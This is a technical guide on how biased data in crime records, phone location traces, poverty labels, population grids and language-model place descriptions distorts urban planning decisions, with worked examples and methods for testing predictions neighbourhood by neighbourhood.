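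Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation of Bogotá by Nil-Jana Akpinar and others, which used district figures for how often people were victims of crime and how often they reported it. Two different models predicted too few hot spots in districts where people seldom report crime. An area can thus be both over-policed for drugs and neglected for burglary. Income is a poor guide to how much crime goes unreported. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) cites an analysis in which neighbourhood poverty lowered reporting only among men.

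#### What to ask the police for

The most useful data for checking a crime model are patrol hours by area and whether a resident or an officer initiated each record. If an area ranks high on officers' discoveries but not on residents' calls, patrols may be the reason. Dividing discoveries by patrol hours also helps. In the example above, Creekside's 100 new records came from 100 patrol days, or one a day. Hillside's rate is unknown because nobody patrolled it.

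A department can fill gaps in its crime records by assigning a small share of patrols at random, whatever the model predicts. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) simulated 105 combinations of discovery rates and patrol effects. Its measure of unequal policing between districts rose from 0.7% to 21.5% on average. The chance of discovering a crime outside the predicted hot spots explained 69% of the variation in this increase, and higher chances meant less inequality.

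Random patrols won't reveal burglaries that victims don't report. To estimate those, a planner needs a victim survey with enough interviews in poor areas. Where no such survey exists, *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) suggests comparing an area's mix of recorded crimes with that of similar areas. An unusual mix is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show how many crimes went unrecorded.

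### Phone location data

Planners use phone locations to estimate where people travel, which helps them decide where to run buses and predict where an epidemic will spread. Analysts usually check whether the sample includes enough people from each area, but people in the sample can also differ in how much data their phones produce. Suppose the sample has 1,000 users in Hillside and 1,000 in Creekside, all making two trips a day. If phones log 80% of the trips in Hillside and 40% in Creekside, the data will contain 1,600 trips a day from Hillside and 800 from Creekside, and counting the users in each area would not reveal the error.

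den Nijs, Omodei and Sekara (2025), in *Data Bias in Human Mobility is a Universal Phenomenon*, studied this in the ten largest American cities, using about 2 million people whose apps shared their location in April 2019. In New York, a fifth of users produced about 60% of the data points. The Gini coefficient was 0.54, almost the same as the city's 0.55 for income. In Philadelphia it was 0.60 for data and 0.53 for income. The paper's summary compares data with wealth, but these figures are for income, which is usually spread more evenly than wealth.

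The imbalance affects the travel patterns an analyst would extract. When the researchers split New York's users into 20 groups by how much data they produced, the groups travelled between broadly the same places but in very different proportions. The heaviest producers made far fewer trips in Manhattan and more in Staten Island than the lightest. A bus model trained on the pooled data would give too much weight to travel in Staten Island.

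To see who produced less data, the researchers assigned each user to the census tract where their phone was usually located at night, then used each tract's demographics to predict its median number of data points. Poorer tracts and those with more Black residents generally produced less data, but the size of the effect varied between cities.

| Largest estimated effect on a tract's data, relative to the city's median tract | Lower end | Higher end |
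|---|---|---|
| High poverty | −4.9% in San Jose | −14.5% in Phoenix |
| High share of Black residents | −1.4% in San Jose | −16.4% in Los Angeles |

Tracts with many graduates produced up to 7% less data in New York but up to 24.6% more in San Antonio. A model fitted to one city often failed in another, and in half the cases a model trained on nine cities did considerably worse on the tenth. A national adjustment for poverty or race could therefore make some cities' data worse.

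These neighbourhood effects are small compared with the differences between individuals. In New York, the fifth of users with the most data points averaged about six times as many as everyone else, so most of the inequality probably lies within neighbourhoods. The study also left out anyone with fewer than about one data point a day, a common cleaning step, so it can't show how the users with the least data differ from the rest. Changing how a model samples its training trips can reduce gaps in its predictions, but only for people who are in the data.

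The check has to use data from the planner's own city. For each neighbourhood, the planner can compare the number of users per resident, the median number of data points per user, and the share of users that cleaning removes. The planner can then count passengers for a few days at bus stops in richer and poorer areas. If 1,000 people board in each area and the phone data contain 160 of those trips in Hillside and 80 in Creekside, the data capture 16% and 8% of trips, making Creekside's demand look half as large as Hillside's.

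## Following data errors into predictions and planning decisions

An error in phone data can enter a bus model in two places. In the last example, phones logged 160 of 1,000 bus trips in Hillside and 80 of 1,000 in Creekside. If analysts use phone trips as an input and passenger counts as the label, the model can learn that one logged trip stands for about 6 passengers in Hillside and 12 in Creekside. This works only if another input, such as settlement type, separates the two neighbourhoods, and if phones keep logging the same share of trips. If it doesn't work, analysts will see the error when they compare the predictions with the passenger counts.

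If the analysts have no passenger counts and use the phone trips as the label, the model learns that Creekside has half of Hillside's demand. A test on held-out phone trips will then score this as correct. More phone data won't help, because the error of an average has two parts:

typical error² = bias² + variance / n

Here n is the number of observations, the variance measures how widely they scatter, and the bias is how far off they are on average. If survey labels overstate wealth in poor districts by 10 points on average, and single observations scatter by 20 points, the random part of the error is 4 points with 25 observations and 0.4 with 2,500. The bias stays at 10 points, so the larger sample makes a wrong estimate look more certain.

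Random noise in an input flattens its relation to the label, as it does with night-time lights, and adding more places doesn't fix this. If the label is correct, though, the analyst can at least detect the problem.

### A label with no urban poverty in it

*Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (Algama, Chandana and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear case of label error. The researchers mapped poverty in Sri Lanka's 13,985 smallest administrative divisions using phone records, satellite images and other map layers. The label came from an index of housing, utilities and possessions in the 2012 census. Their best models found 83% of the divisions in the lowest-scoring quarter, while picking the darkest divisions at night found 45%.

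The 1,925 divisions that the researchers marked as poor in the training data are all rural, so the model had no example of a poor urban division. Sharper images or more phone records could not supply one. The researchers warn that this does not mean Sri Lanka has no urban poverty. An index of this kind can rate a crowded tenement with piped water and electricity above a farmhouse without them, even if the tenants spend most of their income on rent.

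The index also differs from estimates of household consumption. Among 331 larger divisions, it identified only 17 of the 25 poorest by consumption, so a model that copied the index perfectly would still miss eight. That count is rough because the consumption figures are partly modelled and share census data with the index. Multiplying 83% by 17/25 would not give an overall success rate, because the two figures concern different areas and cutoffs.

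### Why predictions shrink toward the mean

Predictions can be systematically wrong even when every label is right. Suppose two areas look identical in all the layers, but one has a true wealth of 20 on a scale from 0 to 100 and the other has 40. The model must predict the same value for both. Predicting 30 gives a total squared error of 200, while predicting 20 gives 400. Training that minimises squared error therefore leads the model to predict 30, which is too high for the poorer area and too low for the richer one.

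Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, describe this as hedging. If the training data contain thousands of places with wealth near 70 and only one at 80, the model will pull its prediction for a similar-looking place at 80 down toward 70. They approximate the overall pattern with a straight line:

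prediction = k × truth + m

The factor k lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller k means more shrinkage. Its size follows from how training works. A least-squares prediction is, ideally, the average true wealth of all the places that look alike, so its errors are unrelated to the prediction itself. The covariance between prediction and truth then equals the variance of the predictions, which gives

k = covariance(prediction, truth) / variance(truth) = variance(prediction) / variance(truth)

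The last ratio is the share of variation that the model explains. A model that explains 60% of the variation in wealth should have a k of about 0.6. The line also passes through the average, so m = (1 − k) × average wealth. If k is 0.6 and the average is 50, m is 20.

An area with a true wealth of 20 then gets a prediction of 0.6 × 20 + 20 = 32, and an area at 80 gets 68. A programme for areas with predicted wealth below 30 would exclude the first area. To qualify, an area would need a true wealth below (30 − 20) / 0.6, or about 16.7.

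Multiplying by 0.6 and adding 20 keeps the areas in the same order, so this kind of shrinkage would not affect a programme that selects the poorest fifth. In practice, predictions also scatter around the line, which changes some ranks.

A good accuracy score doesn't rule out the problem. Pettersson and colleagues note that satellite models now explain nearly 80% of the variation in wealth, but with a k of 0.8 the same cutoff would still exclude areas with a true wealth between 25 and 30. When they plotted predictions against survey values for African survey clusters held out of training, the model overestimated wealth in poorer places and underestimated it in richer ones.

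Shrinkage also changes how much money an area receives. If a government pays in proportion to how far an area falls below 50, the area at 20 should receive 30 units per resident but gets 18. Shrinkage distorts evaluations by the same factor. If a programme assigned at random raises wealth by 10 points, a comparison based on predictions will on average show a gain of only 6, and the government may cancel a programme that works.

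### When a model mostly detects whether a place is urban

Towns are easy to recognise in satellite images, and in most countries they are richer than the countryside. A model can score well nationally by separating the two and learning little about differences inside each. Its predictions then shrink toward the average of the area's own group:

prediction = group average + k × (truth − group average)

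Suppose average wealth is 60 in urban areas and 40 in rural ones, and k is 0.4 inside each group.

| Area | True wealth | Predicted wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Poor urban area | 25 | 60 + 0.4 × (25 − 60) = 46 |
| Average rural area | 40 | 40 + 0.4 × (40 − 40) = 40 |
| Better-off rural area | 50 | 40 + 0.4 × (50 − 40) = 44 |

Now the ranks are wrong as well. The poorest of the three areas looks like the richest, so a programme for areas below 45 would help the other two and miss the poorest. Raising the cutoff doesn't solve this, because any cutoff high enough to include the poor urban area also includes every rural area with a true wealth below 55.

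Random error has the opposite effect. An area at the bottom of a ranking can only move up, so noise tends to make the poorest areas look better off than they are. Where most of the poorest areas are rural, this takes aid away from the countryside. Which effect is larger depends on how closely poverty follows the urban-rural divide.

### The ten-country experiment

Aiken and colleagues tested this in 2023 in Colombia, Honduras, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, Peru, the Philippines and the United States. They summarised satellite images of each area as about 4,000 numbers. They then trained a regression on three-quarters of the areas and predicted wealth in the rest, repeating this for 100 random splits. They measured wealth using asset indexes in most countries, household income in the United States and estimated consumption in India.

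| Measure | Whole country | Urban areas only | Rural areas only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with survey wealth | 0.71–0.83 | 0.51–0.74 | 0.40–0.82 |
| Share of the poorest 20% of areas found | 54–71% | 46–65% | 38–73% |

The ranges cover the ten countries. In every country, the correlation within urban areas, rural areas or both was clearly lower than the national correlation. Urban areas were harder to rank than rural areas in seven countries and easier in Colombia, Peru and the United States.

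The researchers also trained a model to predict only whether an area was urban. Wealth and urbanisation are weakly related in India and the United States. In some of the other countries, the urban model's output ranked areas by wealth nearly as well as the wealth model did. The gap in rank correlation between the two models ranged from 0.07 to 0.26 across those other countries.

Part of the drop within groups would occur with any model, because wealth varies less among urban areas than across a whole country, and errors of the same size change a ranking more when the areas are closer in wealth. The drop still matters to a city government, which has to choose among urban areas. The national figures may also somewhat overstate accuracy, because random splits put neighbouring areas in both the training and the test data. In Sri Lanka, Algama and colleagues found that the share of poor divisions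 identified was 87% with random splits and 83% when district-sized groups of neighbouring divisions were held out together.

In the simulated aid programmes, selecting the areas with the lowest predicted wealth tended to give rural areas in eight countries 1 to 5 percentage points less of the aid than selecting by survey data would have. In the Philippines and the United States, it gave rural areas 2 to 3 points more, at the expense of the urban poor.

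To test whether ordinary noise could explain this, Aiken and colleagues added random errors, as large on average as the satellite model's, to the survey wealth data. The noise made rural areas look too rich in most countries, usually by more than the satellite model did. But in the Philippines and the United States, the satellite model's errors went in the opposite direction from those caused by the noise. These two countries had the weakest overall predictions and relatively weak links between wealth and urbanisation, which fits the idea that the model associated built-up land with wealth and so missed poor urban areas.

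Most of the mistakes don't show up as a shift of a few percentage points between the urban and rural shares. If a programme finds 60% of the poorest areas, 40% of the areas it selects are wrong, even when the urban and rural shares are exactly right. Adjusting the predictions separately for urban and rural areas improved the shares only when the researchers already knew which areas were urban.

### What phone records and embeddings add

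Aiken and colleagues suggested that phone data might help distinguish richer from poorer areas within cities, but later evidence is not very encouraging. For Togo and Côte d'Ivoire, *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (2026) reports correlations with an asset index of 0.44–0.60 for national models, 0.33–0.51 for urban models and 0.32–0.37 for rural models. Phone data therefore seem to share some of satellite data's weakness in distinguishing wealth within cities.

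In Sri Lanka, a model combining satellite and map layers with phone records found 86% of the 25 poorest larger divisions by the asset index, compared with 69% using the layers alone and 67% using phone records alone. For the 100 poorest small divisions, the figures fell to 55%, 44% and 34%. The combined model's advantage may be overstated because it also used features that a neural network had extracted from satellite images, and Algama and colleagues could not confirm that the network had never been trained on the test labels.

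Ranking was still harder in Sri Lanka's towns, with a rank correlation of 0.52 compared with 0.76 in rural areas. Errors were about 11% larger in the third of divisions that differed most from their neighbours than in the third that differed least. Divisions that differ from their neighbours include both poor settlements beside rich suburbs and rich enclaves in poor districts, and the study doesn't separate them. When the researchers trained the model on eight provinces and tested it on the ninth, it found 94% of the poorest quarter of divisions in the Western Province and 46% in the Northern Province, where choosing at random would have found 25%.

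Tan and colleagues argue that a poverty map's real resolution is the scale at which its predictions stay accurate, whatever the size of its pixels. By that standard, a map with 100-metre pixels may have only district-level resolution.

General-purpose satellite embeddings could change this, since they contain far more information about each place than a handful of layers. *Applying foundation model embeddings towards urban livability evaluation* (Khot, Zhou and Wang, 2026) tested how well three of them, AlphaEarth, AnySat and TerraMind, help predict an official Dutch score for how pleasant each 100-metre square is to live in. The basic model used satellite images, building heights, night-time lights and lists of nearby places. Khot, Zhou and Wang trained it with and without the embeddings on nine areas and tested it on four others (three cities and the rural community of Beesel). The table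 shows the typical error in the overall score, which runs from about 3.3 to 4.9.

| Test area | Basic model | With AlphaEarth | With all three embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eindhoven | 0.095 | 0.089 | 0.090 |
| Hengelo | 0.119 | 0.107 | 0.110 |
| Dordrecht | 0.114 | 0.106 | 0.105 |
| Beesel | 0.078 | 0.082 | 0.073 |

AlphaEarth and TerraMind both reduced the error in all three cities but raised it in Beesel. AnySat helped in two of the cities and did worst of the three embeddings in Beesel. Some combinations of embeddings recovered the loss. Khot and colleagues suspect that the embeddings reflect mostly urban training data. The evidence for this is thin, because Beesel is a single place and the AlphaEarth results there varied by about 0.006 between training runs, more than the 0.004 rise in error. It is still a reason for planners to check rural and outlying areas separately.

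The Dutch score is also a flawed label because reported crime is one of its 47 characteristics. A neighbourhood where victims seldom call the police will look safer than it is, and better embeddings would reproduce that error more closely.

The embedding that Zhang and colleagues tested improved population predictions least in Nigeria, where planners need the improvement most. With a random forest, it raised the share of variation explained from 67% to 76% in the United States, from 29% to 43% in Brazil, and from 13% to 19% in Nigeria. A model that explains 19% of the variation will predict values close to the average for nearly every area. The Nigerian labels for 2023 must also be estimates, given the age of the country's census.

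### Language models that describe and rate places

Analysts can now ask a language model what is in a neighbourhood instead of looking for a map layer. In *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, Chen, Weng and Moro (2026) checked such answers by asking five models for ten restaurants in each of 304 neighbourhoods in Boston, New York, Chicago, Houston and San Francisco. They repeated the request for 320 invented users.

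On average, 31% of the names matched no real restaurant nearby. The share was higher in neighbourhoods with fewer visitors, fewer online reviews and fewer graduates. After the researchers accounted for those factors, it was also higher in richer neighbourhoods, so models knowing less about poor areas doesn't fully explain the pattern. Some of the unmatched restaurants may exist but be missing from the commercial listings used as reference data. When the researchers repeated the check with 2026 listings, the ranking of neighbourhoods by unmatched share stayed almost the same, but a restaurant with no online presence could be missing from both sets of listings.

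The share of unmatched names fell with newer models, from 35% with GPT-4o-mini to 24% with GPT-6 Luna, and from 32% to 24% between two versions of Google's Gemini. Web search reduced the share significantly in only two of the five cities.

When the researchers gave the models a list of 100 real restaurants to choose from, invented names disappeared. The models still never chose 41.5% of the restaurants on the lists, and all five left out the same 19%, compared with the roughly 2% expected if their omissions were independent. An analyst who asks a model to list clinics would be wise to supply the health ministry's register and ask about each clinic by name, because a request for the main clinics could leave out the same places each time.

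Ratings are riskier than lists. In *Seeing Is Locating*, Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026) tested six decision models, which are language models that assign probabilities to a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Companies use them as cheap classifiers. The researchers asked each model to rate how intelligent, moral, hard-working, likeable and attractive the residents of 2,000 places around the world were. No evidence could justify such ratings, so an unbiased model should give every place the same score or a random one. All six models rated places with higher infant mortality, a proxy for poverty, lower on all five traits.

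The size of the bias depends on how it is measured. The study's score multiplies three factors: the rank correlation between ratings and infant mortality, the average spread of the ratings, and the square of the share of questions answered. GPT-6 Luna scored close to zero on intelligence because it rated almost every place about 5.0 out of 10, but the small differences between its ratings still followed infant mortality. If a poor district gets 4.98 and a rich one 5.02, a cutoff of 4 treats them alike, while a ranking puts the poor district below the rich one. Simple shrinkage does the reverse, distorting decisions based on cutoffs but leaving ranks unchanged.

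Wongso and colleagues found that the models depend heavily on place names. Given a name, the models ranked places by population density, built-up land and night-time light fairly well, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.87. Given only coordinates, all except GPT-6 Luna had correlations of 0.40 or less. If few people have written about an informal settlement, its name may give such a model little more information than its coordinates. The study compared places across the world, so its results don't show how a model would rate two neighbourhoods of one city.

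### How flood exposure changes with the grid

Errors in geospatial layers also affect planning figures that are calculated without a trained model. *New estimates of flood exposure in developing countries using high-resolution population data* (2019) overlaid one map of land with a 1% chance of flooding in any year on three population grids in 18 countries. The estimated number of people at risk was 134 million with LandScan, 122 million with WorldPop and 101 million with HRSL. In Uganda, the estimate fell from about 4 million with LandScan or WorldPop to 1.66 million with HRSL.

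HRSL's figure is probably lower because it places people only in squares with a detected building, while the other two put some people on empty riverbanks. That makes its figure more believable where the banks really are empty, but it may be too low where poor families have built shacks there that the satellite software missed.

Other comparisons give similar spreads. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2025) found that switching grids in South Asia changed the estimated flood-exposed population by between −10% and +38% relative to HRSL (*Evaluating the impact of gridded population datasets variability on flood exposure estimates*). In Sweden, where detailed official data exist, *Global population datasets overestimate flood exposure in Sweden* reports that GHS-POP did better than WorldPop.

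A population grid's close match with the census can be misleading when the grid is used to estimate flood exposure. In *Exploring the Impact of Multi-Source Gridded Population Datasets on Flood-Exposed Population Estimates*, Bersabe and Jun (2025) compared seven grids for the Gangnam district of Seoul and recommended their own 30-metre grid, which agreed almost perfectly with census counts for 22 neighbourhoods. But they had made that grid by dividing those same counts among its squares, so the totals had to agree. The test doesn't show whether the grid puts people on the correct side of the flood line within a neighbourhood.

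The settlement layer matters as much as the grid. In *Exposed yet unmapped*, Trento Oliveira, Campomanes and colleagues (2026) modelled floods in six African cities. They estimated that 23% of Nairobi's built-up area was exposed using the Global Human Settlement Layer, and 13% using Google's building map. For Kisumu, the estimates were 29% and 17%. The Global Human Settlement Layer counts roads and open ground as built-up, which raises the city total. But in crowded informal settlements such as Mukuru in Nairobi, it showed less built-up area than Google's map. A city using this layer could therefore overestimate its total exposure and underestimate exposure in one of the places where most people would need help.

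Errors in the population grid can also change how neighbourhoods rank by risk. Suppose a flood would reach half of Creekside and a tenth of Hillside, putting 30,000 and 6,000 people at risk. The population grid has 14,571 people in Creekside and 87,429 in Hillside, so overlaying the flood area on it would give about 7,300 and 8,700. The city would underestimate the total by more than half and build its flood defences in Hillside first. *LandScan mosaic enables high-resolution gridded population estimates with explicit uncertainty* describes a milder case in a real municipality, where the choice of grid hardly changed the share of people in each flood-risk zone but did affect which areas ranked as priorities.

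### Where the clinics go

Hillside and Creekside each need six clinics. Because the population grid relies on an undercount and a settlement layer with a gap, and spreads people evenly, it gives Hillside 8.7 clinics and Creekside 1.5, or nine and one in whole clinics. Hillside would have one clinic for every 6,667 residents, and Creekside would have one for 60,000.

Fixing the number of clinics in advance doesn't help much. If the city has money for 12 and divides them using the grid's population figures, Hillside gets 10 and Creekside gets 2. A minimum population is worse, because Creekside gets none if the city builds clinics only in neighbourhoods with more than 15,000 residents.

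The table shows what happens if the city corrects only one of the three errors.

| What the city corrects | Clinics for Hillside | Clinics for Creekside |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.7 | 1.5 |
| The undercount | 10.3 | 1.7 |
| The gap in the settlement layer | 8.2 | 2.0 |
| The even spread of people | 6.1 | 4.1 |
| All three | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Correcting the undercount alone gives Hillside 1.5 more clinics and Creekside 0.3, even though 15,000 of the 18,000 people the census missed live in Creekside. The grid spreads the recovered people over the mapped land, most of which is in Hillside. Correcting how the grid distributes people first helps Creekside far more, though which correction helps more could differ in another city.

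Errors in population and wealth also multiply. Suppose the city plans free clinics by the number of poor residents. If 60% of Creekside's residents are poor, the true number is 36,000. If shrinkage lowers the predicted share to 45%, the city will multiply that by the grid's estimate of 14,571 residents and plan for about 6,600 people, less than a fifth of the true number.

International products have the same weakness. *Global maps of travel time to emergency and tertiary hospitals* (2026) takes its population data from GHS-POP, in squares about 1 km wide. Counting people in the wrong one of two adjacent neighbourhoods barely changes a country's average travel time, but a ministry that used such maps to choose between Hillside and Creekside could repeat the error. After the clinics open, Hillside's nine will record more visits than Creekside's one. If the health department estimates future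 need from those visits, the next plan will favour Hillside again, much as extra patrols lead to more recorded crime.

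## Testing predictions neighbourhood by neighbourhood

A planner can catch the clinic error before construction by comparing the population grid with an independent count in each neighbourhood. A comparison for the whole district would barely show the error.

| | True population | Population grid | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creekside | 60,000 | 14,571 | −76% |
| Hillside | 60,000 | 87,429 | +46% |
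| District | 120,000 | 102,000 | −15% |

The district's error is small because Hillside's surplus offsets more than half of Creekside's shortfall.

### Six steps in order

1. Name the decision. Sharing out clinics by population needs a different test from paying the poorest fifth of areas.
2. Choose the groups that the decision could harm, such as informal settlements or new housing at the urban edge. Assign areas to groups using field visits or recent images, not the model's output. If an analyst sorts areas by predicted wealth, a poor area with a high prediction joins the rich group, and its error drops out of the poor group's average.
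3. Find reference data that share no source with the model.
4. Choose an error measure that fits the decision.
5. Choose the test areas, including their size, their borders and their distance from the training data.
6. State the uncertainty as a range for the difference between groups, not only as a pass or fail.

Analysts should settle these choices before they look at any errors, because someone who has seen the results can pick groups and borders that produce the result they want. Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026), in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, propose a similar order for audits of decisions such as lending. A regulator first declares which people are comparable and how much geographic variation a fair system may show. Flood insurance can reasonably cost more in a wet valley than in a desert, but living in a low-income neighbourhood should not lower someone's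 credit score.

They also found that a fairness threshold set in one city can be wrong for another. Their measure looks at pairs of comparable people and counts those in which the person living among more members of a protected group gets the worse outcome. Some of these pairs occur by chance, so even a fair system scores above zero, by an amount that depends on who lives where. In simulated cities of 800 residents, a threshold taken from other cities wrongly flagged up to 21% of fair systems, when the target was 5%. Setting each city's threshold from simulated fair outcomes for that city reduced this to between 3.4% and 6.2%. However, the recalibrated audit caught only 22% of the unfair systems, so passing it is weak evidence of fairness.

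### Matching the error measure to the decision

Signed error is the prediction minus the reference value, averaged over a group. It suits decisions about amounts, such as the number of clinics or the size of a payment. Rank error is the difference between an area's position in the predicted order and its position in the true order, which matters when a repair crew works down a list. Recall at a fixed budget suits programmes that can help only a set number of areas, k:

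recall = qualifying areas among the k selected / all qualifying areas

These measures can give conflicting results for the same model. Aiken and colleagues found that satellite models generally overestimated wealth in rural areas and underestimated it in urban ones. Yet in Nigeria, the Philippines and the United States, the models ranked rural areas as poorer than they were. Simulated programmes gave rural areas extra aid in the Philippines and the United States, as those ranks would suggest, but too little in Nigeria. Nigeria's result probably differs because only ranks near the cutoff affect who gets aid, while the average rank error includes every area. An analyst testing an aid programme should therefore simulate who would get aid.

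| Decision | Measure | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Divide something by amount | Signed error for each group | Opposite errors within a group |
| Treat areas in order | Rank error for each group | Large gaps between adjacent ranks |
| Help a fixed number of areas | Recall for each group | How many people live in the missed areas |

Recall should be compared with chance, because random selection also finds more of the target areas as the budget grows. In Sri Lanka's Northern Province, the model of Algama and colleagues found 46% of the target areas when the programme covered a quarter of the province and 97% when it covered three-quarters. Random selection would have found 25% and 75%. Precision, the share of selected areas that qualify, equals recall when the programme selects as many areas as qualify, so reporting both adds no information in that case.

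Recall also usually counts areas rather than people. If a programme reaches four poor areas with 10,000 residents each and misses one with 60,000, its recall is 80% by area and 40% by population.

### Equal accuracy with unequal outcomes

A model can be equally accurate for two groups and still favour one of them. In a hypothetical programme for the 50 poorest of 200 areas, the model classifies 90% of areas in each group correctly.

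| | Informal areas | Formal areas |
|---|---|---|
| Number of areas | 100 | 100 |
| Truly poor | 40 | 10 |
| Poor areas selected | 30 | 10 |
| Other areas selected | 0 | 10 |
| Correctly classified | 90% | 90% |
| Recall | 75% | 100% |

Suppose a model selects 50 places and makes ten mistakes in informal areas and ten in formal areas. If every mistake in informal areas excludes a place that qualifies, and every mistake in formal areas includes one that doesn't, informal areas get 30 of the 50 places when they should get 40. Estimated amounts are skewed in the same way if a grid is typically 20% off in both groups but too high in one and too low in the other. Analysts should therefore report missed places and wrongly selected places separately, and state whether each estimate is too high or too low.

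### How the size and borders of areas change the result

The modifiable areal unit problem is that statistics for areas depend on how the areas are drawn. Merging small areas into larger ones changes the result (the scale effect), and so does redrawing the borders while keeping the number of areas the same (the zoning effect). Both effects appear in an example with four square blocks, each with 10,000 residents. A population grid assigns 14,000 people to each of the two western blocks, which are formal, and 6,000 to each of the two eastern blocks, which are informal.

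| Test areas | Errors | Typical size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Four blocks | +40%, −40%, +40%, −40% | 40% |
| Western half and eastern half | +40%, −40% | 40% |
| Northern half and southern half | 0%, 0% | 0% |
| Whole district | 0% | 0% |

The grid and the people are the same in every row. The grid would appear perfect if tested on the northern and southern halves, because each half contains one formal and one informal block.

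The average signed error is zero in all four rows, which fits the earlier research that *A Unified Theory of Scale* (2026) describes. Simulations in the 1990s found that averages barely change when areas are merged, while correlations and regression slopes vary a lot. In 1934, Gehlke and Biehl had already found that correlations rose as they merged adjacent census tracts. A high correlation between a model and survey data for districts therefore does not guarantee a high one for neighbourhoods. The slope for night-time lights similarly changed between districts and provinces.

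*B-Fair* (2026) warns that zone-based fairness scores fluctuate in the same way. *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* (2026) gives an example in which 54% of 52 people get a negative result, but the rate is 90% in one small part of the map. A single set of zones can fail to show this difference. Jafta and colleagues cite work showing that an analyst can exploit this sensitivity to steer a model toward a chosen fairness result.

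Analysts should start with the area that the decision uses, such as a clinic's catchment. They should then draw borders around informal settlements so that each test area contains mostly one kind of housing, and repeat the test with smaller areas and with one other set of borders. If the gap between groups appears in only one version, they should report every version.

### Random or separated test areas

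Analysts who can't pay for new fieldwork usually test a model on labelled areas set aside from training, but they disagree about how to choose those areas. Random selection scatters the test areas among the training areas. A spatial hold-out removes whole districts, sometimes with a buffer around them, so that a model can't score well by reproducing the area next door, as in the São Paulo study. The choice can change how accurate a model appears. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) cites a forest map that explained between 14% and 53% of the variation, depending on the test.

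In *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) argue against spatially separating test data from training data. They took a complete map of forest biomass in part of the Amazon as the truth, trained a model on 500 points, and compared each test's estimate of the error with the error over the whole map. They repeated this 500 times. When the training points were spread evenly or at random, random test points gave a nearly correct estimate of the error, while spatial hold-outs greatly overestimated it. When the training points were clustered, random test points underestimated the error, and spatial hold-outs still overestimated it.

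A new random sample from the whole mapped area gave estimates that were right on average every time. Its points can be next to training points without biasing the estimates, because the random draw represents near and distant places in their true proportions. However, the experiment tested separation severely, with an exclusion distance of 350 km in a region 928 km wide, so the models often had to predict conditions unlike any in their remaining training data.

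Linnenbrink and colleagues reproduced the experiment and added a case in which the model had to map a new region. In that case, random test points gave far too optimistic estimates of accuracy, and even the spatial hold-outs gave somewhat optimistic ones. They propose making the test about as difficult as the model's real use. The analyst measures the distance from each place on the final map to the nearest training area, then chooses test areas whose distances to the remaining training areas have a similar spread. This worked well in every case except the new region.

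The choice of test areas depends on where the labels come from. If survey teams visited neighbourhoods scattered across the whole city and the model fills the gaps, random test areas are appropriate, which is why Aiken and colleagues used random splits. If the surveys covered one city and planners want to use the model in another, the analyst should hold out whole cities. If the surveys covered only some districts, holding out whole districts is closer to the real task.

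*Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* (2023) cautions that methods suited to judging a model may not be suited to estimating a finished map's accuracy. Ben-David (2026), in *Spatial Dependence in the Self-Response*, shows that the choice of test can also reverse a comparison between models. The study predicts the share of households that did not mail back their 2010 census form in 71,076 American tracts. The model that fitted the data best relied partly on the rates in adjacent tracts, and was the weakest of the leading candidates when tested on whole regions left out of training.

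None of these methods helps if the labels contain no informal settlements, because every test area then comes from a formal neighbourhood, however the analyst separates them. Only new reference data can show how the model performs in Creekside.

### How many areas to test

Suppose the errors of individual areas in each group have a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, and the analyst wants to detect a 20-point difference between the average errors of informal and formal areas. With n areas in each group, the standard error of that difference is 40 × √(2/n). For a result to be significant at the 5% level, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of this, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all:

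20 = 2.8 × 40 × √(2/n)

n = 2 × (2.8 × 40 / 20)² ≈ 63 areas per group

Detecting a 40-point difference takes only 16 areas per group, while a 10-point difference takes about 250.

This assumes that the areas are a random sample. Blocks in the same settlement tend to have similar errors, so testing several blocks in each of a few settlements provides less information than testing the same number of blocks chosen at random. If the analyst tests seven blocks in each of nine settlements, and errors within a settlement have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the estimate is 1 + (7 − 1) × 0.5 = 4 times as large as it would be with 63 independent blocks. The sample then provides about as much information as 16 independent blocks.

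Many cities can't supply 63 informal areas. There are several ways to cope:

- Test every one. If a city has 25 informal settlements and the analyst checks them all, their average error has no sampling error. What remains is any error in the reference data.
- Test more formal areas. With 40 informal areas, about 146 formal ones give the same chance of detecting a 20-point difference. With fewer than 32 informal areas sampled from a much larger number, no quantity of formal ones is enough.
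- Report a range. With 20 areas per group and an observed difference of 15 points, the 95% range is roughly −10 to 40. That is compatible with no difference and with a very large one, so the analyst shouldn't report that the model treats the groups equally.
- State the smallest difference that the test could reliably detect, which is about 35 points with 20 areas per group.

Combining several cities also enlarges the sample, but the averaging can hide a problem that exists in only one of them. Repeating a random split many times doesn't create new data. Algama and colleagues repeated theirs 1,000 times and point out that the spread of results shows how much the score depends on the split. It doesn't show how the score would change with a new census or another measure of poverty.

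### Scoring how errors cluster

Comparing groups can miss a problem that follows no group the analyst thought of. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *GeoBS*, offer a software package that scores how a model's errors cluster in space. It draws a circle around a location, divides the circle into patches, and compares the mix of right and wrong predictions in each patch with the mix in the whole circle. The patches can be squares, rings or wedges, which respectively reveal errors that concentrate at a certain scale, change with distance from the centre, or lie in one direction. For right-or-wrong predictions,

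score = sum over patches of (patch's share of the points) × [p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

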